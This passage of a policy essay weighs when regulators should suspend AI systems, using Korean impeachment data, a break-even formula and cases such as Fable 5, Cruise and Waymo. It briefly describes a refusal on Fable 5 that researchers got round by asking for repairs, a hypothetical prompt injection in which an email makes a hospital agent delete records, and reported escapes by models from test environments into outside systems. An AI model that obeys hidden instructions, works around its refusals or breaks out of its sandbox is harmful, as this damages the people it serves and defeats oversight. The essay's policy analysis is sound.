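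Those Korean cases depended on legal questions, but an AI case may require new experiments, some of which are quick. In the Fable 5 dispute, a tribunal would first have wanted to know whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and an independent laboratory could have repeated Anthropic's tests within days. Outside experts were willing to give an opinion. The Atlantic Council reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making the same point as Anthropic, though most of them had presumably not seen Amazon's report.

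It would have taken longer to find out what a determined attacker could achieve by developing Amazon's method further. After five days, a tribunal could have decided whether the government had enough evidence to keep Fable 5 offline during that investigation, but not whether Fable 5 was safe.

There are also few organizations that could do the testing. Anthropic and ARI agree that the market for independent evaluators is still immature. CAISI is the obvious alternative, but the Atlantic Council calls it underfunded and notes that it has no confirmed director. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan to require checks before release, warned that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It added that with only about five leading laboratories, a government team might work faster and more independently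 than a new private industry. Having so few laboratories also makes the task more manageable for a tribunal, which might hear only a few cases a year.

Regular inspections would make an emergency review easier. ARI wants government examiners to supervise each large developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the biggest banks, so they would already know the system when an accusation arose. The White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, but auditors paid by a developer are not an ideal source of evidence about it. Anthropic itself warns of "evaluator shopping", companies looking for the most generous evaluator, and suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to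 a suspension.

Evidence about a jailbreak also has to be kept from the public, because publishing the method would help people use it. A tribunal could still review it in a closed hearing, as American judges already do with trade secrets and classified material. The government could show the evidence to a developer's lawyers if they had security clearances. A hearing with only the government present would be much less useful, because nobody there would have both the knowledge and the motive to challenge the technical claims.

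The more serious danger is that a tribunal without expertise will approve whatever the regulator asks for. An advisory report from neutral experts would help, as would adding technical members, like the economists and accountants who sit alongside lawyers on Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal. Even then, the members might be reluctant to release a system five days after officials had called it a threat to national security. They would be blamed for releasing a dangerous system, but few people would notice the harm from keeping a safe one offline a little longer.

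The law also has to specify what happens if the tribunal misses its deadline. A suspended Korean president stays suspended however long the Court takes. Under ARI's plan the order lapses, so a dangerous system could go back online before an overloaded court had looked at the evidence. A developer that expected to lose would therefore benefit from delay, as a regulator in the same position might under the Korean rule. One remedy would be to let the tribunal extend the order once, for a few days, if it explained in writing what evidence it was waiting for.

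## The case for leaving the system running until a final finding

Suspending an AI system for even a five-day review leaves customers without it for five days. An impeached American president stays in power unless the Senate convicts, and a regulator could treat an AI system the same way. The system would stay online unless a tribunal issued a final ruling against it. Before that ruling, the regulator could order only narrower measures, such as disabling one function.

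Few critics of the Fable 5 order argued for a rule that would leave a system running until a final finding. Most objected to how the government had used its power, and several wanted Congress to write a better rule. But some of their arguments also count against a careful suspension.

### Opponents of the order and opponents of the power

The largest protest came from security researchers. On June 14, two days after the order, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter asked them to lift the controls. A signer could still want the government to be able to suspend a more dangerous model.

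Other critics explicitly accepted such a power. MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did not follow a clear, impartial process. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argued that companies must be able to know the rules in advance and that officials must treat like cases alike. All three could support suspension under set standards.

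The clearest argument against having a shutdown power at all is CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*. It opposes a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain incidents. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the US government developed in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article argues that Congress should instead require simulated attacks on AI systems, stronger security and clear liability. The comparison is weak for hosted models because their developers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in one evening.

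Several think tanks opposed requiring government approval before release, which is a different power from suspension. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns of long delays, and AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than startups. Neither argument rules out suspending a single model after an incident. The R Street Institute, which favors limited government, condemned the June order and called for durable, predictable rules, but did not say whether those rules should include a power to suspend.

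### Users and defenders who lose the tool

A suspension hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. In June they had no warning or transition period, as CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, observed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) discusses how a company can protect itself by keeping a second model ready. The company must then pay for and test a backup it may never need.

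The security researchers added that a suspension can help attackers by taking a tool away from defenders. Krikorian reports that Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in a single release. Attackers had other models they could use. In a simulated cyberattack by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Around the time of the ban, Chinese companies released two capable models that anyone could download, although Krikorian doesn't claim that they matched Mythos.

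If attackers can switch to another model, though, so can defenders. The researchers' best answer is that defenders switch more slowly. The head of the security company Nozomi Networks told SC Media that defenders must follow policies that attackers can ignore. A bank may need weeks to approve a new supplier and may never approve a Chinese one, while a criminal can change models in an afternoon.

The argument also applies differently to the two suspended models. Stamos said Fable 5 could not search the whole kernel of the Linux operating system for security bugs. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he thought only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations of a flaw into fully autonomous attacks. Attackers could therefore replace Fable 5 more easily than Mythos 5. But only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, so switching it off mainly took it away from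 defenders.

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report, gave the most detailed technical defense in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they asked for repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that Anthropic could not block without making the model worse at fixing bugs. But such a script may test a repair by trying to exploit the flaw, so an attacker might be able to use it against an unrepaired computer.

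Moussouris had seen export controls hurt defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among dozens of countries, covered "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also applied to sharing information about vulnerabilities. She was on the American team that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The security blog flyingpenguin pointed out that Moussouris and three others who signed the June letter had also worked on an April paper that described AI-driven attacks as a step change and warned that defenders could not keep up. The letter played down the same abilities. Both documents could be right if other models had caught up in two months, or if the warning applied to Mythos more than to Fable 5, but the change in emphasis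 makes the letter less persuasive.

Krikorian's figures also suggest that defenders were held up more by fixing flaws than by finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and the projects had fixed 97. With about 1,500 flaws still unfixed, defenders could more easily go a few weeks without a tool that found flaws than without one that helped fix them.

### Power over disfavored companies

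Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when Lutnick restricted its models. The R Street Institute points out that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using them, and that Lutnick's order did not restrict OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5. It also warns that any later administration could use the same power against any company it found inconvenient.

By June 26 the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The request makes it less likely that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, but it supports the broader complaint that officials were restricting models without published rules.

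The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that controls whether a company may sell its product can extract concessions from that company. It cites China, where a light registration requirement for algorithms gradually became a licensing system. The institute was writing about approval before release, but a suspension creates the same pressure. Independent review reduces this pressure only if the company can hold out until the ruling. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that informal arrangements like the one in June are in some ways worse than formal licensing, because outsiders cannot examine or challenge them.

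A government can also abuse measures narrower than suspension. A minister who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could order its developer to stop it from answering political questions, and fewer people would notice than if the whole service were suspended. An order to restrict one function therefore needs independent review too.

### Investment and candid reporting

The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do before it could release a model as capable as Mythos. The Out of Control newsletter article *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* predicted that more unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. The R Street Institute expected foreign buyers to look for suppliers Washington could not switch off.

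These predictions mostly concern the effects of unpredictability. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, replies that companies can budget for a scheduled review, whereas a sudden shutdown could cost them almost any amount. Investors would presumably worry less if the government rarely used its power to suspend systems and published the criteria for doing so, though foreign customers might still dislike depending on how the government used that power.

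Even if the power to suspend a system is fair and predictable, a developer that knows reporting an incident could take its product offline has a reason to report late, describe the incident as narrowly as possible or avoid looking for its cause. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu and Moran's bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. When setting a fine for breaking the law, officials would have to consider whether the developer had disclosed the breach voluntarily. But a developer that promptly reported an incident would get no similar credit when the secretary decided whether to shut its system down.

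The June order did not stop companies from disclosing incidents. In July OpenAI revealed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI companies disclosed more break-ins by agents during testing, including into government websites. But these incidents happened in tests, so disclosing them did not necessarily put a product in use at risk. A better test of candor would be whether a company disclosed a serious fault in a profitable product when nobody outside the company had noticed it.

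Lieu and Moran's bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which would let developers test aggressively without fearing that the results could trigger a shutdown. But according to CyberScoop's article, it would also exclude the kind of incident that prompted the bill.

### What narrower measures can stop

Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while a more serious one might lead to restricted access and more detailed records of use. The measures in the AI Kill Switch Act include slowing a system down, disabling an ability and returning to an earlier version. Both proposals reserve suspension for the worst cases, but opponents of suspension could adopt only the milder measures.

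Suppose a hosted AI agent maintains computer systems for 4,000 organizations, including 60 hospitals. It deletes one hospital's appointment records, and the developer finds that it was following an instruction an attacker had hidden in an email.

The developer could disable the agent's ability to delete files. Within minutes, that would protect all 4,000 customers from another deletion, and the agent could continue most of its other work. But an attacker could still tell the agent to overwrite the records with blanks or send them to a stranger, unless the developer disabled those abilities too.

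Restricting access for the 60 hospitals would protect patients, but the other customers would still be exposed. Restricting access works better when the danger comes from users, as with a jailbreak, because the developer can limit the model to people it has vetted. But the vetting has to be thorough. The R Street Institute notes that an email address and an internet location reveal little about who a user is, and an approved user can pass the model's answers to someone else.

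A tighter filter could block emails that seem to contain hidden instructions. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 suggests that a filter can be very effective against a known method. But an attacker who sends thousands of emails may need only one to get through, and can try new wording. Filters also block legitimate work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new classifier slows defenders down and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. She opposed the suspension and also opposes the narrower measure that replaced it.

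With human supervision, a hospital employee would have to approve every deletion. This could stop the attack if the employee understood what the agent was about to delete. But if the agent asked for approval 300 times a night, the employee would probably start approving requests without reading them. Supervision by the customer is useless against a malicious customer, who would approve the harmful action.

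The regulator could also give the developer two weeks to repair the agent. A deadline puts pressure on the developer without interrupting the service, but it doesn't protect anyone until the repair is ready, so the regulator would need to combine it with another measure. The deadline also has to be realistic, and Anthropic's new classifier took more than two weeks.

A sensible order for this incident would disable deletion everywhere, require human approval for other changes to hospital records, and set a deadline for a better filter. Most customers would keep most of the service, and it would be much harder for an attacker to repeat the damage.

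### When nobody knows the fault yet

The strongest reply is that these measures work only if the developer has identified the fault and can isolate it from the rest of the system. On the first morning, the developer in the example might know only that the records were gone. The cause could be a hidden instruction, a bad update, the hospital's own software or the agent's mistaken belief that nobody needed the files. A filter for suspicious emails wouldn't fix a bad update, and returning to an earlier version wouldn't stop an attack that also worked on that version. If the regulator guessed wrong, the agent might damage another hospital while everyone thought the problem was under control.

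Some of the critics' own arguments support this reply. AEI argues that government testers cannot certify a model as safe because even developers with full access cannot predict or eliminate its errors. If so, a developer also can't be sure that disabling one function has contained an unexplained fault. Krikorian observed that days after the order, Anthropic and David Sacks were giving incompatible accounts of it, and that no public evidence showed which was right. And if Moussouris is right that the ability to repair code cannot be separated from the ability described in Amazon's report, then no filter can remove the danger without removing much of the benefit. A regulator that considered the danger unacceptable would have little choice but to suspend the model for at least some users.

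The reply is weaker for agents, because a developer can limit what an agent is allowed to do without knowing why it went wrong. With read-only access to files, the agent could not delete any more records. It could still leak them if it could send messages, so the developer would have to block those too. Limiting permissions does not work when the answers themselves are dangerous, such as a chatbot's usable instructions for making a biological weapon. If nobody knows which questions produce those answers, the developer cannot block them reliably and may have to take the whole chatbot offline.

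Even then, the suspension could be short. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review to check the specific claim against earlier tests of the model, followed by a temporary order based on the findings. Once the reviewers know which function is at fault and can disable it, the regulator no longer has a good reason to keep the rest of the system offline until the final ruling.

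## How often suspensions are reversed, and how often they would have to be right

South Korea's National Assembly has impeached 16 officials since the Constitutional Court opened in 1988, and the Court has ruled on every case. It removed three officials and reinstated twelve, and the other, a judge, had retired before the ruling. If leaving a dangerous AI system running does far more harm than halting a safe one, a regulator could have good reason to suspend systems even if most of its suspensions turned out to be wrong, though a record like the Assembly's would make it look reckless.

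### The Korean record since 2004

The days below run from the Assembly's vote to the ruling, or to retirement in the judge's case.

| Official | Impeached | Days suspended | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roh Moo-hyun, president | March 2004 | 63 | Reinstated | Breaches not grave |
| Park Geun-hye, president | December 2016 | 91 | Removed | Abused her office to benefit a friend |
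| Lim Seong-geun, judge | February 2021 | 24 | Case dismissed | Had already left office |
| Lee Sang-min, interior minister | February 2023 | 167 | Reinstated | No breach of the disaster safety law |
| Ahn Dong-wan, prosecutor | September 2023 | 252 | Reinstated | Only four of nine justices for removal |
| Son Jun-sung, prosecutor | December 2023 | 594 | Reinstated | Breaches not grave |
| Lee Jung-seop, prosecutor | December 2023 | 272 | Reinstated | Charges not specific enough |
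| Lee Jin-sook, broadcasting regulator | August 2024 | 174 | Reinstated | Only four of eight justices for removal |
| Three senior Seoul prosecutors | December 2024 | 98 each | Reinstated | No proven abuse of their discretion |
| Choe Jae-hae, head of the audit board | December 2024 | 98 | Reinstated | Breaches not grave |
| Cho Ji-ho, police chief | December 2024 | 371 | Removed | Blocked lawmakers during martial law |
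| Park Sung-jae, justice minister | December 2024 | 119 | Reinstated | No proof that he aided martial law |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | December 2024 | 111 | Removed | Declared martial law unlawfully |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | December 2024 | 87 | Reinstated | Breach not grave |

When the Court reinstated Han Duck-soo on March 24, 2025, the Assembly had impeached 13 officials of Yoon's administration. The Court had decided nine of those cases, and all nine officials were back in office, according to Asia Business Daily's *Han Deok-su Impeachment 'Dismissed'... Return of Acting President*. Of the other four, the Court removed Yoon in April and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, in December. It reinstated Yoon's justice minister six days after removing Yoon, and the prosecutor Son Jun-sung in July. Cho is the only official below the president whom the Court has ever removed. He and the Seoul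 police chief had stationed about 300 officers around the Assembly's entrances, and some lawmakers had to climb fences to get in and vote against martial law, as Newsday (2025) reported.

The Court reversed 12 of 15 suspensions, or 80 percent, not counting the retired judge. It reversed one of the three suspensions of presidents and 11 of the 12 others, or 92 percent.

Thirteen of the 16 impeachments came from one conflict, between Yoon's administration and an Assembly in which the opposition Democratic Party had a majority, so these figures reflect that conflict more than the suspension rule. The three Seoul prosecutors faced the same accusation about the same investigation, so their cases are effectively one case counted three times. A parliament that used impeachment less aggressively might have a much lower reversal rate under the same law.

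The size of the vote predicted the outcome well. The Assembly impeached Park Geun-hye with 234 votes, Yoon with 204 and Cho Ji-ho with 202, and the Court removed all three. It removed nobody impeached with fewer than 200. If the two-thirds requirement for impeaching presidents had applied to every official, only four of the 16 suspensions would have gone ahead, and the Court would have reversed only Roh's. Parties might have voted differently under a stricter rule, and three removals are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, members of the president's own party helped pass all three motions that led to removal, and an accusation is more credible when people with a reason to reject it accept it.

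The requirement of six votes for removal doesn't explain the reversals. Leaving aside Roh's case, where the count is secret, no more than four justices ever voted to remove an official who went back to work, so a simple majority rule would have produced the same results.

The reinstated officials were out of office for between 63 and 594 days, and half of them for about four months or more. Four of the suspensions in the table lasted longer than the 180 days that the law gives the Court. The Seoul prosecutors were suspended for less than the eight or nine months that Asia Economy had expected, but still for more than three months, over charges that every justice rejected.

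Another suspension may follow soon. On December 9, 2026, the Democratic Party, which now governs, and four small allies filed a motion to impeach Jo Hee-dae, the chief justice of the Supreme Court (Yi, 2026, *Chief justice faces impeachment push from ruling party*). The party has 161 seats and needs 151 votes, so it could suspend Jo alone. It objects to his conduct during martial law and his court's handling of an election law case against President Lee Jae Myung. In November it also cited his refusal to recommend another candidate for a vacant Supreme Court seat (Bahk, 2026, *Ruling party outlines grounds to impeach chief justice*).

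The opposition calls the motion an attempt to save the president from trial. Cha Jin-ah, the law professor who had encouraged the Seoul prosecutors to seek an injunction, told Yi that Jo had refused to send court staff to the martial law command and had no clear legal duty to do more. The suspension would also leave the Supreme Court with 11 justices eligible for full-bench cases, only one more than the minimum.

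### Reinstated officials who later faced criminal trials

A reinstatement shows that the Assembly did not prove grounds for removal to enough justices, not that the official was innocent. Criminal courts have since convicted two of the reinstated officials over the martial law crisis for which the Assembly had impeached them.

The Assembly accused Han Duck-soo of helping Yoon to impose martial law, partly by suggesting a cabinet meeting that would make the declaration look lawful. It also accused him of obstructing special investigations and refusing to appoint three Constitutional Court justices. The Court found no evidence that Han had taken active steps such as recommending the meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Constitutional Court reinstates PM in impeachment trial*. Four justices found that his refusal to make the appointments was unlawful but not grave, and a fifth found no breach.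 Two others thought the Assembly had needed a two-thirds vote because Han was acting president, and one voted to remove him.

In January 2026 a trial court sentenced Han to 23 years in prison for his part in the insurrection, and an appeals court cut that to 15. On November 19 the Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back (The Korea Times, *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han*, 2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court found him not guilty over what he did before the declaration, including suggesting a cabinet meeting. But the court held that he took part in the insurrection afterwards by pressing ministers to sign the decree and discussing how to blockade the Assembly and cut off power and water to news outlets. It also upheld his convictions for falsifying a document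 and having it destroyed.

Both courts therefore cleared Han over the cabinet meeting, which had been central to the impeachment. The Assembly's broader accusation, that he had aided the insurrection, looks much stronger now than it did in March 2025. The appeals court still has to reconsider the case, so his final sentence and the exact list of his crimes are not settled.

The overlap is closer for Park Sung-jae, the justice minister. The Assembly impeached him on claims of rebellion, according to JURIST's *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motions against Justice Minister and Police Chief* (2024), and all eight justices voted to reinstate him. In June 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of insurrection and abuse of power and sentenced him to 25 years in prison, five more than prosecutors had requested. He had ordered officials to check how many detainees the prisons could hold, according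 to JURIST's *Former South Korea justice minister sentenced to 25 years imprisonment*. Prosecutors also accused him of considering whether to send prosecutors to the martial law command and of calling in the staff who handle travel bans, according to *박성재, 내란 항소심서 징역 9년⋯1심 대비 16년 줄어* (조, 2026).

In October an appeals court acquitted Park Sung-jae of some charges and cut his sentence to nine years, according to *‘내란 가담’ 박성재 前법무, 2심 징역 9년… 1심보다 16년 감형* (이, 2026). The remaining conviction still concerns the conduct central to his impeachment. The most likely reason for the different results is that the Constitutional Court ruled in April 2025, before the special counsel who prosecuted him started work that June. A tribunal that quickly reviews an AI incident likewise risks clearing a system before investigators have found the best evidence.

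Waiting for that evidence also has a drawback, because it prolongs the suspension. Son Jun-sung was suspended for 594 days because the Court paused his impeachment trial until his criminal case ended. The Assembly had accused him of passing criminal complaints against political opponents to a parliamentary candidate before the 2020 election. A criminal court sentenced Son to a year in prison, but an appeals court acquitted him and the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal. Financial News' *Constitutional Court Unanimously Dismisses Impeachment of Son Jun-seong in 'Prosecution Service' Case* (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court nevertheless found the accusation partly true, because he had breached his duty of political neutrality, but did not consider the breach grave enough to remove him.

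The Assembly suspended Lee Sang-min, then interior minister, over the 2022 Halloween crowd crush in Seoul that killed 159 people. The justices unanimously found that he had not broken the disaster safety law, although four of them thought some of his remarks afterwards were undignified, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Impeachment Trial of Minister Lee Sang-min*. Prosecutors also charged Lee over martial law, but Yoon declared it more than a year after that ruling, so the charge has no bearing on whether the suspension was justified.

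Counting the suspensions of Han Duck-soo and Park Sung-jae as correct lowers the reversal rate from 80 to 67 percent overall, and from 92 to 75 percent when presidents are excluded. That may be too generous to the Assembly, because a suspension is supposed to prevent harm while the case is pending, and both men had committed their crimes before they were suspended. Park Sung-jae did at least pose an obvious danger, because a justice minister has authority over the prosecutors who might investigate him. An AI system with a serious defect differs from a guilty official because it will usually keep doing the same damage until someone repairs it.

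### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance that a system is dangerous, *h* the net harm it does each day if it is dangerous and keeps running, and *c* the benefit that people lose each day if a regulator halts a safe one. Suspending the system is better on average when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The two sides are equal when *p* is *c*/(*c* + *h*), which is the break-even probability.

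This is Posner's formula for injunctions with daily harms in place of total ones. Posner built on a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf, who argued that a judge deciding before trial should try to minimize the irreparable loss a wrong decision would cause. Luther Swygert, who sat with Posner on the 1986 case, objected in dissent that judges weigh things nobody can quantify. His objection is stronger for a new AI system, whose dangers nobody has measured. The formula is still useful for seeing which assumptions a decision depends on.

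Suppose that halting a safe system costs $10 million a day and leaving a dangerous one running costs $90 million a day. Suspension breaks even when the probability that the system is dangerous is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. If a regulator faced ten such systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, it could expect nine to be safe. Suspending all ten for a day would waste $90 million on the nine safe systems and prevent $90 million of harm from the dangerous one. The regulator could therefore be following a sound rule even if nine in ten of its suspensions were reversed.

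Nine in ten is also the highest reversal rate this rule should produce over many cases, because a careful regulator would suspend only systems whose chance of being dangerous is at or above the break-even point. If half of the suspended systems had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and half had a 50 percent chance, seven in ten would be safe. A reversal rate that stayed above 90 percent would be a sign that the regulator was suspending too readily. A very low rate could mean that the regulator had excellent evidence, or that it was leaving dangerous systems online until it was almost certain.

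The Court confirmed one in twelve of Korea's suspensions of lower officials. By the formula, that record is justified only if leaving a dangerous official in office does at least 11 times as much harm per day as suspending a blameless one. That ratio is easy to believe for a police chief who had just helped to blockade parliament, but much harder to believe for a prosecutor accused of dropping a case too easily. The Assembly suspended both under the same rule.

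The formula should count only harm that the suspension would prevent. If attackers could switch to other models and do two thirds of the damage anyway, only 30 of the 90 units would count, and the break-even probability would rise to 25 percent. This is Anthropic's argument about Fable 5, expressed in numbers. If a good fallback model let customers keep most of the benefit, so that they lost 4 units a day during a halt, and the halt still prevented all 90 units of harm, the break-even probability would fall to about 4 percent.

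A regulator could also justify almost any halt by inflating *h*. If it assumed a harm of a million units a day, a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough. A tribunal should therefore question the estimate of harm at least as closely as the estimate of probability.

### When the length of a suspension matters

In the simple formula, length makes no difference to the decision, because each extra day adds to both sides in the same proportion. Length starts to matter if stopping has a fixed cost, *F*, such as the work of moving customers to another model and back. A dangerous system would have to stop eventually, so this cost is wasted only if the system is safe. For a suspension of *T* days, the condition becomes

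*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × (*c* × *T* + *F*)

With the same daily figures and a fixed cost of 200 units, the break-even probability depends heavily on how long the review takes.

| Length of suspension | Break-even probability | Loss if the system was safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 70% | 210 |
| 5 days | 36% | 250 |
| 19 days | 19% | 390 |
| 63 days | 13% | 830 |

A regulator therefore needs stronger evidence for a one-day halt than for a long one, since a single day of safety rarely outweighs the disruption. A quick review still helps, because the loss from a mistaken suspension grows the longer it lasts. But if most of the loss comes from the interruption itself, even a review that finishes within days can prevent only the smaller part.

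Once the system is off, lifting the suspension can't recover the fixed cost, so the break-even probability for keeping it off is 10 percent again. An official who expects a five-day review might suspend a system with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. That chance is too low to justify the order, but a tribunal could still be right to leave the suspension in place. The tribunal would need to rule separately on whether the official should have issued the order, or the record would not show that such orders were mistakes.

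The regulator should also update the probability during the suspension. If tests in the first week reduced it from 20 to 5 percent, the regulator should restore the service without waiting for a final finding. The daily harm from running or suspending the system may also change. Attackers may rush to use a newly published jailbreak in the first few days, so a halt a month later would prevent little. Or customers may tolerate a week without the system and then leave for good, making the later days of a suspension more harmful.

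### Cruise, DeepSeek and Waymo

Regulators have suspended AI products too, though mostly without review by a body like the Korean Court. The clearest case for a suspension is Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

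California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It declared the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because Cruise had initially shown officials only video from before the dragging. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. The department had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after a collision with a fire engine.

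Later events mostly supported the department. Cruise recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month, before Cruise regained its driverless permits in California. But no court ruled on the suspension, and the false report is better evidence that officials couldn't trust Cruise than that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

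DeepSeek's 72-day pause on new downloads in South Korea in 2025 ended because the company had dealt with a real fault, so it should not be counted as a reversal. During the pause, the privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they had typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and agreed to corrections.

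Waymo's case is still open. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

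The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that figure is right, halting the whole service could have led to more injuries by putting riders back in cars driven by people. But a good average record doesn't show that the cars can cope with closed freeway lanes. Confining the ban to freeways made sense because it covered the situation where the fault had appeared and let the rest of the service continue.

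### Why these cases give no reversal rate

Cruise never got its permits back, and the ban on Waymo has no final result. DeepSeek returned after corrections, and Fable 5 and, in Italy, ChatGPT returned after their developers made changes. No independent tribunal is known to have decided whether any of these five suspensions was justified, so there are no known rulings from which to calculate an AI reversal rate comparable to the Korean one.

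Even if someone judged the cases without a tribunal, there would be far too few to estimate a reversal rate. If the Cruise and DeepSeek suspensions were both justified, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true reversal rate, based on those two cases, would still run from zero to 84 percent. A researcher would need about 60 independent rulings to estimate a rate near 80 percent to within ten points.

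The known cases are also a poor sample because they are the ones that made the news. A developer that quietly withdraws a product after a call from a regulator may leave no public record. Developers can also settle both strong and weak cases. A single reversal rate for suspensions over dragged pedestrians, leaked chats and software vulnerabilities would be little help in judging the next case, because the harm from suspending a system and the harm from leaving it running differ so much from case to case.

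A regulator could learn more from a small number of cases by writing down its estimate of *p* with every order. If it suspended ten systems at an estimated 30 percent and the tribunal found eight of them dangerous, the regulator would have reason to suspend sooner. If the tribunal found all ten safe, the regulator would have reason to doubt its estimates. The Assembly never had to make such an estimate, so the Korean record shows how often its accusations failed but not how confident its members were in them.

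## What a mistaken suspension costs

To use the break-even formula, a regulator has to estimate what people lose when it halts something it should have left running. Roh's suspension is a possible example, since the Court found his breaches too slight for removal, but its effects are difficult to separate from those of an election, terrorist attacks abroad and a turn in world markets that spring. For AI, the best measurements come from Italy, where ChatGPT was offline for four weeks in 2023.

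### Share prices and the won in 2004

On March 12, 2004, the day of the vote, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell 2.43 percent to 848.8. The won lost about 1 percent against the dollar, and the yield on three-year government bonds rose by 0.03 percentage points, according to Asia Business Daily's *Revisiting Financial Market Shocks During Past Presidential Impeachment Crisis*. Finance Minister Lee Hun-jai sent 1,000 letters to international agencies, banks and fund managers assuring them that the economy would stay stable, as Kim and Nesirky (2004) reported in *Chaos as Parliament Impeaches Roh*.

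Share prices had started falling before the vote. The Korean business newspaper Hankyung calculates that the KOSPI lost 5.7 percent over the four trading days from the filing of the motion to its passage, so more than half of the fall came before Roh lost his powers. Investors may have been expecting the suspension or reacting to the political fight that had begun the year before.

World markets were also falling. On March 11, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that the KOSPI lost more than 6 percent that week, while the main indexes lost 4 percent in Hong Kong, 3.2 percent in Tokyo and 2 percent in Taipei. Those three markets fell by about 3 percent on average, so roughly 3 points of the KOSPI's fall can be attributed to all the Korean causes together. This is a crude estimate, because some markets normally react more strongly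 than others to the same news.

The loss was also short-lived. By Hankyung's figures, the KOSPI rose 10.3 percent between the vote and the April election. Foreign investors sold a net 99 billion won of Korean shares in the days before the vote and bought a net 2.9 trillion won afterwards. An analyst at NH Investment & Securities told the paper that investors hate uncertainty most and that passing an impeachment motion resolves some of it. If so, the suspension may have helped share prices, although the improving prospects of Roh's allies or better news from abroad could also explain the recovery.

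The KOSPI fell 2.74 percent on May 14, the day Roh returned to office, which was more than it fell on the day he was suspended. It fell another 5.1 percent on the next trading day. These falls don't show that reinstating Roh hurt the economy more than suspending him did. Hyundai Research Institute's *After the Ruling on the Impeachment of Pres. Roh* lists other reasons for the economy's troubles at the time, including soaring oil prices, China's efforts to slow its economy and an expected rise in American interest rates.

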